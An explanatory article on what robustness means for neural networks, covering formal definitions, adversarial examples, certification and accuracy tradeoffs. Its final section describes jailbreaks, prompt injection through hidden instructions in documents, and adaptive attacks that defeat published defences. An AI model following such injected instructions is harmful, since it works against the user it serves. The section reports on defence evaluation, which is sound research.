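# What It Means for a Neural Network to Be Robust: Invariance, Uncertainty, Explanation and Human Correction

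## What a claim of robustness has to specify

In machine learning, robustness is a trained model's ability to keep working when its inputs differ from those used to build and test it. Engineers, doctors and regulators all ask for it, because a model that does well in the laboratory often does worse in a hospital or on a road, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word. It commonly means that a model's answers stay correct when noise, bad weather or an attacker disturbs the input. Some researchers think a robust network should also explain its decisions, signal when it may be wrong, and let people correct it.

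### Classifiers and test accuracy

Much of the debate concerns neural networks used as classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network consists of many small computing units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results together with another adjustable number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The first layer receives the pixel values, later layers combine them, and the last layer produces a score for each class. A final step turns the scores into probabilities, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability. *Robust Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2023) illustrates this with a network that chooses among dog, cat, horse and bird. The network gives a familiar picture an 89% probability for one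 class and 9% for another. For an unfamiliar, noisy picture, the two probabilities are 53% and 39%.

Engineers train the network by running labelled examples through it and adjusting the weights to reduce the average error. A low error on those examples proves little about how the network will perform on new ones, since it may have memorised them. Engineers therefore split the data, training on one part and testing on the other, which Hardt calls the one simple trick of the field in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). Test accuracy is the share of the held-back examples that the network classifies correctly. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), such scores have become the dominant way of evaluating models. On MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

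A test score supports a forecast only if the training data, the test data and the future data are independent draws from the same distribution. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) spells out this assumption, which statisticians abbreviate to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. If a network gets 950 of 1,000 test photographs right, we can estimate its true accuracy at 95%, with a margin of error of about one and a half points. That margin accounts only for chance in which photographs were drawn, so it doesn't apply to a clinic whose photographs come from a different distribution.

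### Perturbations, distribution shift and a dim examination room

A perturbation is an accidental or deliberate change to an input that should leave the right answer the same. For example, a smear on the lens changes a photograph of an eye but not whether the eye is diseased. A distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a network and the data it receives in use. A shift can occur without perturbations. A clinic whose patients are older than those in the original data will photograph more diseased eyes, even if every picture is perfect. Perturbations that occur often enough also amount to a shift.

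In this hypothetical example, a network screens photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for disease. It is 95% accurate on its test set, which contains only clear photographs. The clinic that buys it has one badly lit room, where patients end up by chance, and 200 of every 1,000 photographs come out dim. The network is 60% accurate on those. It makes 40 errors on the 800 clear photographs and 80 on the 200 dim ones, for a total of 120. Its overall accuracy is therefore 88%, and two thirds of its errors are on dim photographs.

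The performance of real eye-screening networks falls by comparable amounts, though the causes are usually harder to separate. *RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a network ranks abnormal photographs above normal ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.974 on test photographs from the collection used for training and 0.663 on photographs of another population taken with other cameras. Part of that fall is an artefact of unreliable labels in the second collection. *CalibCause* (Sulman, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) compared a network's severity grades with those of human graders. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.746 when training had included photographs from the test site and 0.524 when it had not. Moving only the network's cut-off points between grades, using 200 labelled photographs from the new site, raised agreement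 to 0.597. So some of the loss arose because graders at the new site drew the lines between grades in different places, and not because the pictures looked different.

### The dispute

In their slides, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, two engineers at Georgia Tech, give the usual meaning of robustness as "Correctly predict class even when data is novel". By that standard, the eye network fails in the dim room, and the remedy is to raise its accuracy there from 60% toward 95%.

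In the abstract of *Robustness at Inference*, a tutorial at the 2024 computer-vision conference CVPR, the same two engineers object that such simple "measurements of invariance to noise and perturbations" do not apply in real life. Invariance here means that the output stays the same when the input changes. They say that all neural networks must give people "contextual and relevant explanations", know when they do not know something and what they do not know, and be open to human intervention at the moment of decision.

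The abstract gives no argument for the complaint, but the slides give part of one, both in 2023 and in Prabhushankar and AlRegib's *Formalizing Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024). Unusual data are hard to prepare for in training, often because nobody has them yet. Even if engineers do have them, using them early is a mistake because a network should start with ordinary cases, and concentrating on unusual data late makes the network forget the ordinary cases. Something therefore has to be done at inference, when the finished network receives an input and answers. The series continued in 2025 as "Inferential Machine Learning", according to Georgia Tech's *Talks and Tutorials*.

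This is a good reason to want safeguards at inference, but a weaker reason to give up on measuring invariance. The fall from 95% to 60% is such a measurement, and the clinic would want it before buying. The eight-word standard, however, has a problem as written. The novel data it covers includes "new classes", and a network that can only answer dog, cat, horse or bird will never classify a sheep correctly. Neither side has said which changes matter or how much harm from them is acceptable.

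### A definition with four parts

In 2023, the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote proposed a definition that requires anyone who claims robustness to state those choices explicitly. They build it in steps.

In everyday speech, robustness is a property of one thing, such as a person with a good immune system or a coffee machine that never breaks. Freiesleben and Grote call the thing that should stay stable the robustness target. For a network, the target is usually its accuracy in use, but it can also be a single prediction or an explanation. Stability only makes sense relative to something that varies, so the definition also needs a robustness modifier, which is whatever varies, such as lighting, pixel values, or the wording of a request.

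A claim of robustness also has to specify its domain, the range of changes it covers, because hardly anything is stable under every change to something that affects it. If accuracy stayed the same under any lighting, lighting would have no influence on accuracy, and robustness to it would be trivial. Finally, the claim has to specify a tolerance, the amount by which the target may vary. The tolerance should be small for a model that supports clinical decisions, but it can be much larger for a filter that catches junk mail from fraudulent academic publishers.

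A target is robust to a modifier, then, if no relevant intervention on the modifier within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain, α for the tolerance and d for a measure of distance:

d( T, T | do(M = m) ) ≤ α  for every m in D

The notation do(M = m), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets the modifier M to the value m rather than observing that it has that value. The claim is about what would happen under this intervention, whether or not anyone carries it out.

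For the eye network, let the target be accuracy, which is 95% on clear photographs. The modifier is lighting, the domain contains clear and dim lighting, and the clinic tolerates a fall of 5 points. In dim lighting, accuracy falls 35 points to 60%, so the network is not robust to this change.

The words "for every" mean that each condition in the domain counts, however rare it is. If only one photograph in 1,000 were dim, overall accuracy would hardly change, but the verdict would be the same. (Freiesleben and Grote treat weighing conditions by their likelihood as part of uncertainty, a separate concept.) Anyone who cares about overall accuracy has to choose a different modifier, the share of photographs that are dim. As that share rises from zero to one in five, overall accuracy falls by 7 points. The drop stays within the tolerance up to a share of one in seven.

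### Why comparing dim and clear photographs may mislead

The 35-point gap can count as an effect of the lighting only because the invented clinic assigns patients to rooms by chance.

In real collections of eye photographs, poorer images come more often from patients with disease. Discussing earlier work, Sulman and colleagues report in *CalibCause* that the share of patients with disease serious enough to refer rose from 17.4% to 27.8% as image quality fell in one collection, and from 28.6% to 81.9% in another. Anyone who compares accuracy on poor and good photographs from these collections is therefore also comparing sicker people with healthier ones.

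The clinic could record the same gap in accuracy even if lighting had no effect on the eye network. Suppose the network were 98% accurate on easy cases and 58% accurate on hard ones, whatever the lighting. Suppose staff also sent hard cases to the dim room, so that 95% of the dim photographs showed hard cases but only 7.5% of the clear ones did. The clinic would then record the same 95% accuracy on clear photographs and 60% on dim ones. New lamps would not prevent any errors, because under the definition this network is already perfectly robust to lighting. The clinic should spend its money on a better network or a second reader.

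The formula therefore requires photographing the same eyes in both lights, or darkening the clear photographs by computer and running them through the network again. Computer darkening is easy and keeps the patients the same, but it assumes that artificial darkness resembles the darkness of the room.

### How each part changes the verdict

The table below returns to the random clinic. Each row after the first changes one part of the claim, while the network stays the same. All the figures are invented.

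| Part altered | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance | Change in target | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accuracy | Lighting | Clear, dim | 5 points | 35 points | No |
| Tolerance | Accuracy | Lighting | Clear, dim | 40 points | 35 points | Yes |
| Domain | Accuracy | Lighting | Clear, slightly dim | 5 points | 2 points | Yes |
| Modifier | Accuracy | Camera | Two camera models | 5 points | 1 point | Yes |
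| Target | Share of diseased eyes found | Lighting | Clear, dim | 5 points | 1 point | Yes |

The last row is consistent with the network's poor accuracy in dim light because most of its errors there are false alarms. Suppose a quarter of the patients have diseased eyes. Among the 800 clear photographs, the network finds 190 of 200 diseased eyes (95%) and raises 30 false alarms. Among the 200 dim ones, it finds 47 of 50 (94%) and raises 77 false alarms. Accuracy falls to 60% in dim light, but the detection rate barely changes. A clinic most concerned about missed disease might accept this network, but one with a single overworked specialist could not handle the false alarms.

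Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues make the same point about targets in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on European technical standards. A filter that picks out safe videos for children should let through almost only harmless ones, even if it blocks some good videos. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may put up with false alerts. The choice of target also matters in real measurements. When Sulman and colleagues degraded eye photographs for *RetinaGuard*, the averaged ranking score declined gradually, while the share of unsafe decisions, meaning a wrong screening result or a missed disease, rose from 35.8% on clean photographs to 72.0% under severe blur.

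The domain is a range of values of the modifier, so changing the modifier always changes the domain. The camera is itself a complicated condition. In *From Canon to Nikon* (2026), Tang found that one camera model was more than twice as likely as another to produce photographs of inadequate quality in a Brazilian group of 8,524 patients. The camera's effect on a network's performance varied considerably across twelve diagnostic tasks, so a network can be robust to a change of camera for one disease but not for another.

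The distance d in the formula is also a choice. The example subtracts one accuracy from the other, while Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a score that divides accuracy on the disturbed data by accuracy on the clean data, with 1 as the ideal. The eye network's score is 0.63 in dim light and 0.93 across the whole clinic, and a brochure could accurately report either number.

Four of the five rows would let a salesman truthfully call this network robust. The definition is useful in practice because a buyer learns almost nothing from the word alone, but one who asks for the four parts can see that the third row leaves out the room that causes the trouble.

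### How robustness differs from generalization

A network generalizes, in the ordinary sense, if it makes few errors on new data from the distribution it was trained on. The eye network generalizes in this sense, because it is 95% accurate on clear photographs that were not used in its training. Robustness concerns what happens when the data distribution changes.

A network can generalize well for the wrong reasons. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025), a review of eye-screening research, reports that high accuracy on a study's own data sometimes reflected the camera brand, illumination or field of view instead of the disease. If most of the sick patients in a dataset were photographed with one camera, splitting the data into training and test sets won't reveal the problem, because traces of that camera predict sickness in both.

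Freiesleben and Grote conclude that ordinary generalization is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, does not treat it as necessary. It describes robustness as "orthogonal to performance", so a model that does very badly everywhere still counts as robust because it is consistent.

Oddly, the formula alone leads to the same conclusion as the survey. A network that decides between healthy and diseased by coin toss is about 50% accurate in any light, so its accuracy doesn't change and it counts as robust. Freiesleben and Grote avoid this result by adding a condition outside the formula, that asking about robustness is only meaningful once a model generalizes well enough. The condition is sensible, but it has to be stated, because otherwise a network could be made to count as more robust by making it worse on clear photographs.

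The formula also bounds change in both directions, so a network whose accuracy rises by 10 points under better lighting is "not robust" to lighting. A change in either direction may well be a fault in a prediction or an explanation, but a rise in accuracy is not. Ben Braiek and Khomh adopt the definition, narrow it to predictive performance, and count only degradation. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), from signal processing, gives a similar definition but usefully limits a cost itself rather than the change in it. The cost must stay below a threshold for every value of an uncertain factor. For example, a radar's positioning error must stay below the threshold wherever someone might install the radar. A ceiling on errors rules out the coin-tossing network. For a clinic, limiting both errors and the fall in accuracy seems safer than limiting either alone.

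Many researchers extend "generalization" to cover new distributions and speak of out-of-distribution generalization. Freiesleben and Grote object that this broader term does not specify which distributions count or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. It also applies only to performance, whereas predictions and explanations can be robust or fragile too. And it is not a causal notion, so it gives less guidance on what to repair.

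### Whether the word covers unrelated things

*Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) notes that different communities have understandings of robustness that "overlap only a little". Freiesleben and Grote accept that this is because people build models for different purposes. The maker of a self-driving car worries about attackers, for example, but an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus does not. They still reject the idea that "robustness" is a loose label for phenomena with no common structure. They argue from their definition that if attacks, shifts, unstable predictions and unstable explanations all fit one form, they have a common structure.

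*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) covers 274 publications and identifies eight concepts of robustness. The most frequent concerns disturbed inputs. The others concern missing data, wrong labels, rare classes, feature selection, model design and training, data from new settings, and attacks. The review is a fair test of the theory because it was not written to confirm it. All eight concepts can be described as a target that should hold steady while a modifier varies. For wrong labels, for example, the modifier is the share of training labels that are wrong, and the target is the accuracy of the resulting network.

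The definition therefore passes, but the wrong-labels case also shows that claims of the same form can describe different things. Dim light affects a finished network, whereas wrong labels affect training, and every new set of labels produces a different network. A claim about robustness to wrong labels is therefore about a method for making networks, which is useful to a developer but nearly useless to a clinic that has already bought a network. Evidence about one modifier also doesn't carry over to another. In the table, the eye network withstands a change of camera, but nobody could have inferred from this how it would perform in the dim room.

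The definition, or at least its wording, has still spread. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) describes the central concern as whether performance stays within an acceptable tolerance under specified changes to the input.

The three demands from the CVPR tutorial do not fit the form as stated. A network that attaches an explanation to every photograph meets the demand for explanations, but that demand doesn't specify what varies or what must stay the same. The demand becomes a claim of robustness in Freiesleben and Grote's sense once someone adds both, for instance by requiring that the explanation still point to the same damaged blood vessel when the light drops by half.

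## Robustness as invariance to the worst small change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network misclassify it, with a change so slight that a person would notice nothing wrong. Two research groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, independently described such inputs in 2013 and 2014. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), a tutorial on networks with guaranteed stability, reports that a change too small to see on a screen can flip the answers of many trained networks.

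Adversarial robustness is stability under the worst perturbation within a stated limit. In terms of the four-part definition, the target is a single prediction and the modifier is the pixel values. The domain is every altered version of the image within a distance ε of the original, and the tolerance is zero. For a classifier f and an input x, the condition is:

f(x′) = f(x)  for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

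This definition only requires the answer to stay the same. A network that confidently misclassifies a photograph of an eye can still be robust at that photograph, because it gives the same wrong answer for every slightly altered version. Robust accuracy, which also requires the answer to be right, is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Suppose the invented eye network is right about 950 of 1,000 clear photographs, but for 330 of those, some change within the limit would produce a wrong answer. Its accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 62%. The harmful change can be different for each photograph, whereas the dim room darkens them all in much the same way.

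No ordinary classifier is robust at every input. If you gradually blend a photograph that the network classifies as healthy into one that it classifies as diseased, the classification must change at some point, and right beside that point a tiny change to the image is enough to flip it. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that only very artificial functions are robust everywhere, because they need a strip between the classes where either answer is allowed. Researchers therefore require robustness only at real images, and hope that few of these lie close to a point where the classification changes.

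### Measuring the size of a change

The definition needs a distance d. Most research on images treats each image as a list of numbers and uses distances called norms, which compare two lists entry by entry. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one entry. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 distance is the number of entries that changed.

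The L∞, L2 and L0 distances can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Take an image of 10,000 grey pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.02 gives an L∞ distance of 0.02, an L2 distance of 2 and an L0 distance of 10,000. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 on all three measures. A network can therefore be robust to one kind of change and fragile under the other, so a figure for robust accuracy means little without the norm and the limit. A common limit is an L∞ distance of 8/255. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so each pixel can change by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range.

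### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows why such small changes can matter. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "diseased" if the total is positive and "healthy" if it is negative. Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the total is 2.

No single pixel matters much here. Turning one from black to white moves the score by 0.01, so it would take at least 200 such changes to bring the score down to zero. But an adversary can change all the pixels at once, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative ones. If each pixel moves by ε, each contributes a fall of 0.01 × ε, and the whole score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × ε = 100ε. The score reaches zero when

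ε = 2 / 100 = 0.02

Changing each of the 10,000 pixels by slightly more than 0.02, in the direction that moves the score toward the boundary, flips the label. That is about five of the 256 brightness levels, which a person would hardly see. In general, the smallest L∞ change that brings a linear classifier to its boundary is the size of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. With a million pixels, the same weights and the same score, that change would be 0.0002. Small changes are dangerous when they all push the score the same way, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

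Much the same thing happens in deep networks, although they are not linear. To explain the fragility they had observed, Szegedy's group treated a network as a chain of operations and found very large upper bounds on how much each could amplify a disturbance.

### Four formal definitions

Requiring the answer to stay the same is only one way to make invariance precise. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions that different training methods target, often implicitly. Each sets a condition that must hold for every x within distance ε of an original image x₀. Below, f(x) is the network's list of outputs, f_y(x) is the probability it gives to the true class y, and δ, L and η are numbers the engineer chooses.

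| Definition | Condition for every x with d(x, x₀) ≤ ε | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ | The output moves by at most a fixed amount |
| Lipschitz | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L · d(x, x₀) | The output moves by at most L times as much as the input |
| Classification | argmax f(x) = y | The true class keeps the highest score |
| Strong classification | f_y(x) > η | The true class keeps a probability above η |

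Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL. If the output can move at most 10 times as far as the input, and the input moves by at most 0.1, the output moves by at most 1. Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness, because it allows sudden jumps of up to δ. If the output moves by 0.5 when the input moves by 0.001, it stays within a limit of δ = 1, but Lipschitz robustness would require L to be at least 500.

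Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5, since no other class can then have a higher probability. The implication does not hold for lower η. At η = 0.4, for example, the true class could have a probability of 0.42 while another class has 0.45.

Neither of the first two definitions in the table implies either of the last two, or is implied by either of them. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten digit that a network recognises as a 7 with a probability of only 51%. If a small change raises that to 91%, the label stays the same but the output moves by 40 points, so the network passes the classification test and fails the standard one for any reasonable δ. If the probability instead falls to 49% and the label becomes 9, the network fails the classification test and passes the standard one. For a digit that starts at 85%, the network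 passes both tests if the probability falls to 83% and fails both if it falls to 45%.

Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding the two classification definitions because some images are borderline, and a small change to them should be able to change the label. This advice is reasonable when users see the network's probabilities. But if the eye clinic's software only prints "refer" or "do not refer", a drop from 51% to 49% sends a patient home, and the clinic needs to know how often this can happen.

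The choice also affects training. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of clothing and checked 200 test images with a program called a verifier. With ordinary training, the verifier could prove standard robustness for 0.5% of the images. Training for standard robustness raised this to 65.8%, and training for Lipschitz robustness raised it to 100%. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the Lipschitz condition used in training, with L = 10 and ε = 0.1, limits the output's movement to 1, while the standard test allowed 10. Still, no network satisfied the Lipschitz condition on even one image, so training for a strict property can help a network satisfy a weaker one even if it never satisfies the strict one.

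### Attacks and certificates

Computing robust accuracy exactly would require checking every altered version of every test image, and there are far too many. Researchers instead find upper and lower bounds for it.

An attack is a computer search for a harmful change within the limit. If it finds one, the network is not robust at that image. If it finds none, a better search might still succeed, so the share of images the network still answers correctly under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no change within the limit alters the answer. The network may still be robust where the proof fails, so the share of images with both a correct answer and a certificate is a lower bound. If attacks change 300 of the eye network's 950 correct answers and a verifier certifies 520, its robust accuracy is between 52% and 65%.

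The upper bound has often been far too high. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of known, simple attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was created in response. It tests every network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its maintainers also welcome attacks that experts tailor to a particular defence, especially where the standard ones seem to overestimate robustness.

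Several methods can produce certificates. A complete verifier translates the network into a system of constraints and either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, but the time it needs can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the network's predictions. This gives a guarantee that holds with high probability, but it requires running the network many times. Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel with the range of values it could take and computes the range of every neuron, layer by layer. This is fast, but the ranges widen at each step, so the method can fail to certify an image that is safe.

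The approach that Brau and colleagues describe needs only one ordinary run of the network. If its scores move at most L times as far as the image, and distances are L2, the answer cannot change within a radius of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

With scores of 3 and 1 and L = 1, the radius is 2/√2, or about 1.41. For a classifier with a single score, like the linear one above, the radius is the score divided by L. In that example L is 1 and the score is 2, so the certified radius is 2. The harmful change of 0.02 per pixel also has an L2 length of 2, so the certified radius could not be any larger.

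Engineers usually don't know a deep network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. They can bound L by multiplying the constants of the layers, but ten layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 2 give a bound of 1,024, even though hardly any input is stretched fully by every layer. With such a large bound, they can guarantee that the network's answer will stay the same only for extremely small changes to the input. Designers therefore build each layer so that it cannot stretch distances at all, and train the network to keep its highest score well ahead of the others.

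The gap between the two bounds depends heavily on training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 36.69% of its test answers survived AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 8/255, and a verifier certified 35.84%, so the true figure lies within a range of less than one percentage point. They also trained a network of the same design by adversarial training, which feeds a network altered images during training. That network scored higher under attack, at 41.99%, but the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. Ten images is a small sample, and a failed proof doesn't show that the network is vulnerable. Still, anyone who needs a guarantee would have to choose the first network, despite its lower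 score under attack.

### The best results so far

The table gives the leading RobustBench results, as Bunzel (2026) reports them in *VanillaBench*, and recent certified results. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger ones. The newest RobustBench entry is from 2024, so the attack-based figures are about two years old.

| Images | Limit | Evidence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
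|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | Attack | 93.6% | At most 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | Certificate | 54.8% | At least 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | Attack | 95.5% | At most 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.42 | Certificate | 92.7% | At least 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | Attack | 75.1% | At most 44.8% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | Attack | 78.8% | At most 62.1% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | Certificate | 41.0% | At least 22.4% |

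The certified L∞ result is for SortNet, a specialised design that Melis and colleagues include in their comparison. The certified L2 results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which scaled up networks whose layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs. The largest has two billion parameters. Each row describes a different network, so the "at most" and "at least" figures are not upper and lower bounds on the same value.

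The two ImageNet rows aren't comparable either. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 4/255 produces an L2 distance of about 6, far outside the certified limit of 1. Even so, certification clearly reduces ordinary accuracy much more under the L∞ limit. On CIFAR-10, the certified network's ordinary accuracy is nearly 40 points lower than the RobustBench leader's.

An average can also hide the weakest cases. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave wrong labels to 1% of the training images, choosing ones that seemed easy to push across a decision boundary, and then trained a network with a standard defence. Small changes within the usual limit restored the original label for 91.10% of the mislabelled images whose wrong label the network had learned, while a conventional attack succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images.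 Deliberately mislabelled images are likely to be fragile, so the experiment gives little evidence about how many ordinary ones are. But Jung and Szyller are right that a figure such as "90% robust accuracy" does not describe the inputs that are easiest to attack. A certificate for a particular photograph does not have this problem, and a single counterexample would refute it.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

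Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. Across the leaderboard's four categories, their average accuracy on unaltered images was 7.7 to 29.5 points lower than the best ordinary network's. Part of this gap exists because robustness researchers use older designs. The average gap with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design was 3.5 to 17.5 points.

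Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when a classifier is made robust. Their proof uses an artificial problem with two classes. Each input has one reliable feature, either +1 or −1, that matches the class 95% of the time. It also has many features that are only weakly related to the class. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted by 0.03 towards the correct class. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the shift is now three standard deviations, and a classifier that uses this average is right 99.87% of the time.

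An adversary who can move each feature by 0.06 can turn the shift of +0.03 into −0.03, and the same classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that looks only at the reliable feature stays 95% accurate, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier in this setting with error rate e on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19e, so one with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. Faint features improve ordinary accuracy but don't help against an adversary, so there is a tradeoff in how much a network relies on them.

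Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real images of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. In CIFAR-10, the closest two images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in L∞ distance, while the usual limit on perturbations is 8/255, or about 0.031. If classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at ε, because an image that has moved by at most ε is still more than ε away from every other class. On this view, robust models lose accuracy because training methods are imperfect.

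The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers a finite collection of images. In the artificial classification problem of Tsipras and colleagues, 50,000 sampled inputs would also be far apart. With 10,000 random features, the closest pair from different classes would typically differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, yet the conflict between accuracy and robustness is provable at a perturbation limit of 0.06. The reply depends on separation between all the images that could occur, which nobody can measure directly. The measurement does refute the idea that the images in current benchmarks are too close together to classify robustly.

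Results since then fit Yang and colleagues' view somewhat better. On ImageNet, according to Bunzel, the average robust network of 2019 trailed the best ordinary one in accuracy by about 25 points, and that of 2024 trailed by about 14. Casadio and colleagues also cite work in which the trade-off disappeared as the training set grew. The gap may still level off above zero, though, and anyone who adopts a robust network today has to accept the current loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the leading robust network is roughly 6 points less accurate than the best ordinary one. If robust training lowered the eye network's accuracy by the same amount, the clinic would make 60 more errors per 1,000 clear photographs in return for protection against an adversary it may not have.

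### Whether the worst case is the right case

The main argument for worst-case definitions is that attackers search for harmful changes. Brau and colleagues note that these changes are easy to compute but rarely arise by chance, so ordinary testing will miss them. In the clothing experiments, the condition for standard robustness held in 100% of random samples. For a smaller network with ordinary training, the verifier could prove the same condition for only 0.5% of images. A company that tests with random changes could therefore sell a network that anyone with the right software can fool.

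Another advantage, even when no one is attacking the network, is that guarantees can be combined. Suppose compression software moves each photograph by an L2 distance of at most 0.5 and the camera's electronics move it by at most 0.7. The total is at most 1.2, so a network with a certified radius of 1.41 gives the same answer despite both. Average accuracies don't combine this way. A network that is 90% accurate on compressed photographs and 90% accurate on noisy ones could be much less accurate on photographs that are both.

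Justin Gilmer and colleagues object in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that few real attackers have to keep their changes tiny. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone who uploads a forbidden video can crop it, add a frame or change the colours, as long as viewers still want to watch it. Attackers can also try unaltered inputs until the network makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues looked for realistic cases in which an attacker needed the change to be imperceptible and found no compelling one.

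This is a more specific form of Prabhushankar and AlRegib's complaint that measurements of invariance do not apply in real life, and it is hard to answer for the eye clinic. A patient who wanted a false diagnosis, perhaps for an insurance claim, could have a sick relative's eye photographed instead. Tiny limits also leave out the clinic's known problem, the dim room. If the room reduces a pixel's brightness from 0.6 to 0.3, the change is almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255, so even a sound certificate at that limit would not cover it. Raising the limit that far would not solve the problem, because it would also allow changes that alter what the picture shows.

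RobustBench defends research on small pixel changes partly by citing work in which this research helped networks withstand other disturbances or made them easier to interpret. Each application needs its own evidence of those benefits. The objection to focusing on tiny pixel changes, however, still leaves in place the requirement that a system withstand every change in the set relevant to its use. A video filter has to withstand everything uploaders can do to a video, even though nobody can express that as a distance between pixels.

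### Language models

Researchers can't use pixel distance for language models. Text has no equivalent of a change of 0.02 to every pixel, and adding the single word "not" can reverse a request. The certificates described above are also hard to apply to these models. Brau and colleagues explain that attention, the mechanism by which most language models relate words to one another, has no finite Lipschitz constant. They know of no attention-based network certified at radii comparable to those of conventional image networks.

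One replacement is to measure how much the output changes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a thesis, defines robustness through the divergence between a model's token probabilities before and after a change to its input. This resembles standard robustness in Casadio and colleagues' sense, but it doesn't settle which rewordings should count as small.

Security researchers mostly limit the attacker instead of the change. They specify which part of the text the attacker controls, what the attacker can see and how many attempts the attacker gets, then count how often the model does something forbidden. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get harmful material out of the model. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks,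 while an adaptive attacker changes tactics in response to the defence.

Static tests have proved very misleading. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that used instructions to keep a model focused on its user's request let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but over 95% of adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets, so the results don't show how much a criminal would have to spend on an attack. They do refute the original claims, because a defence must be judged against the best attack that the rules allow.

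Results from 2026 are less uniform. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested 100 kinds of harmful request. Fixed attacks succeeded on 33 of them without the defence and 11 with it. An adaptive attacker with ten attempts succeeded on 72 without the defence and 48 with it. The defence reduced successes by a similar number in both tests, 22 and 24, but someone who saw only the fixed test would expect 11 successes against the defended model, not the 48 an adaptive attacker achieved. Most of the rise didn't depend on feedback, since an attacker who never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 70 without the defence and 41 with it.

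*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes a prompt injection detector that also did clearly worse under adaptive attack. On one benchmark, it could still be configured to keep the attackers' success rate below 10%. Training on simple paraphrases of attacks helped the detector against much stronger attacks that were not in its training data, although the benefit varied considerably between tasks.

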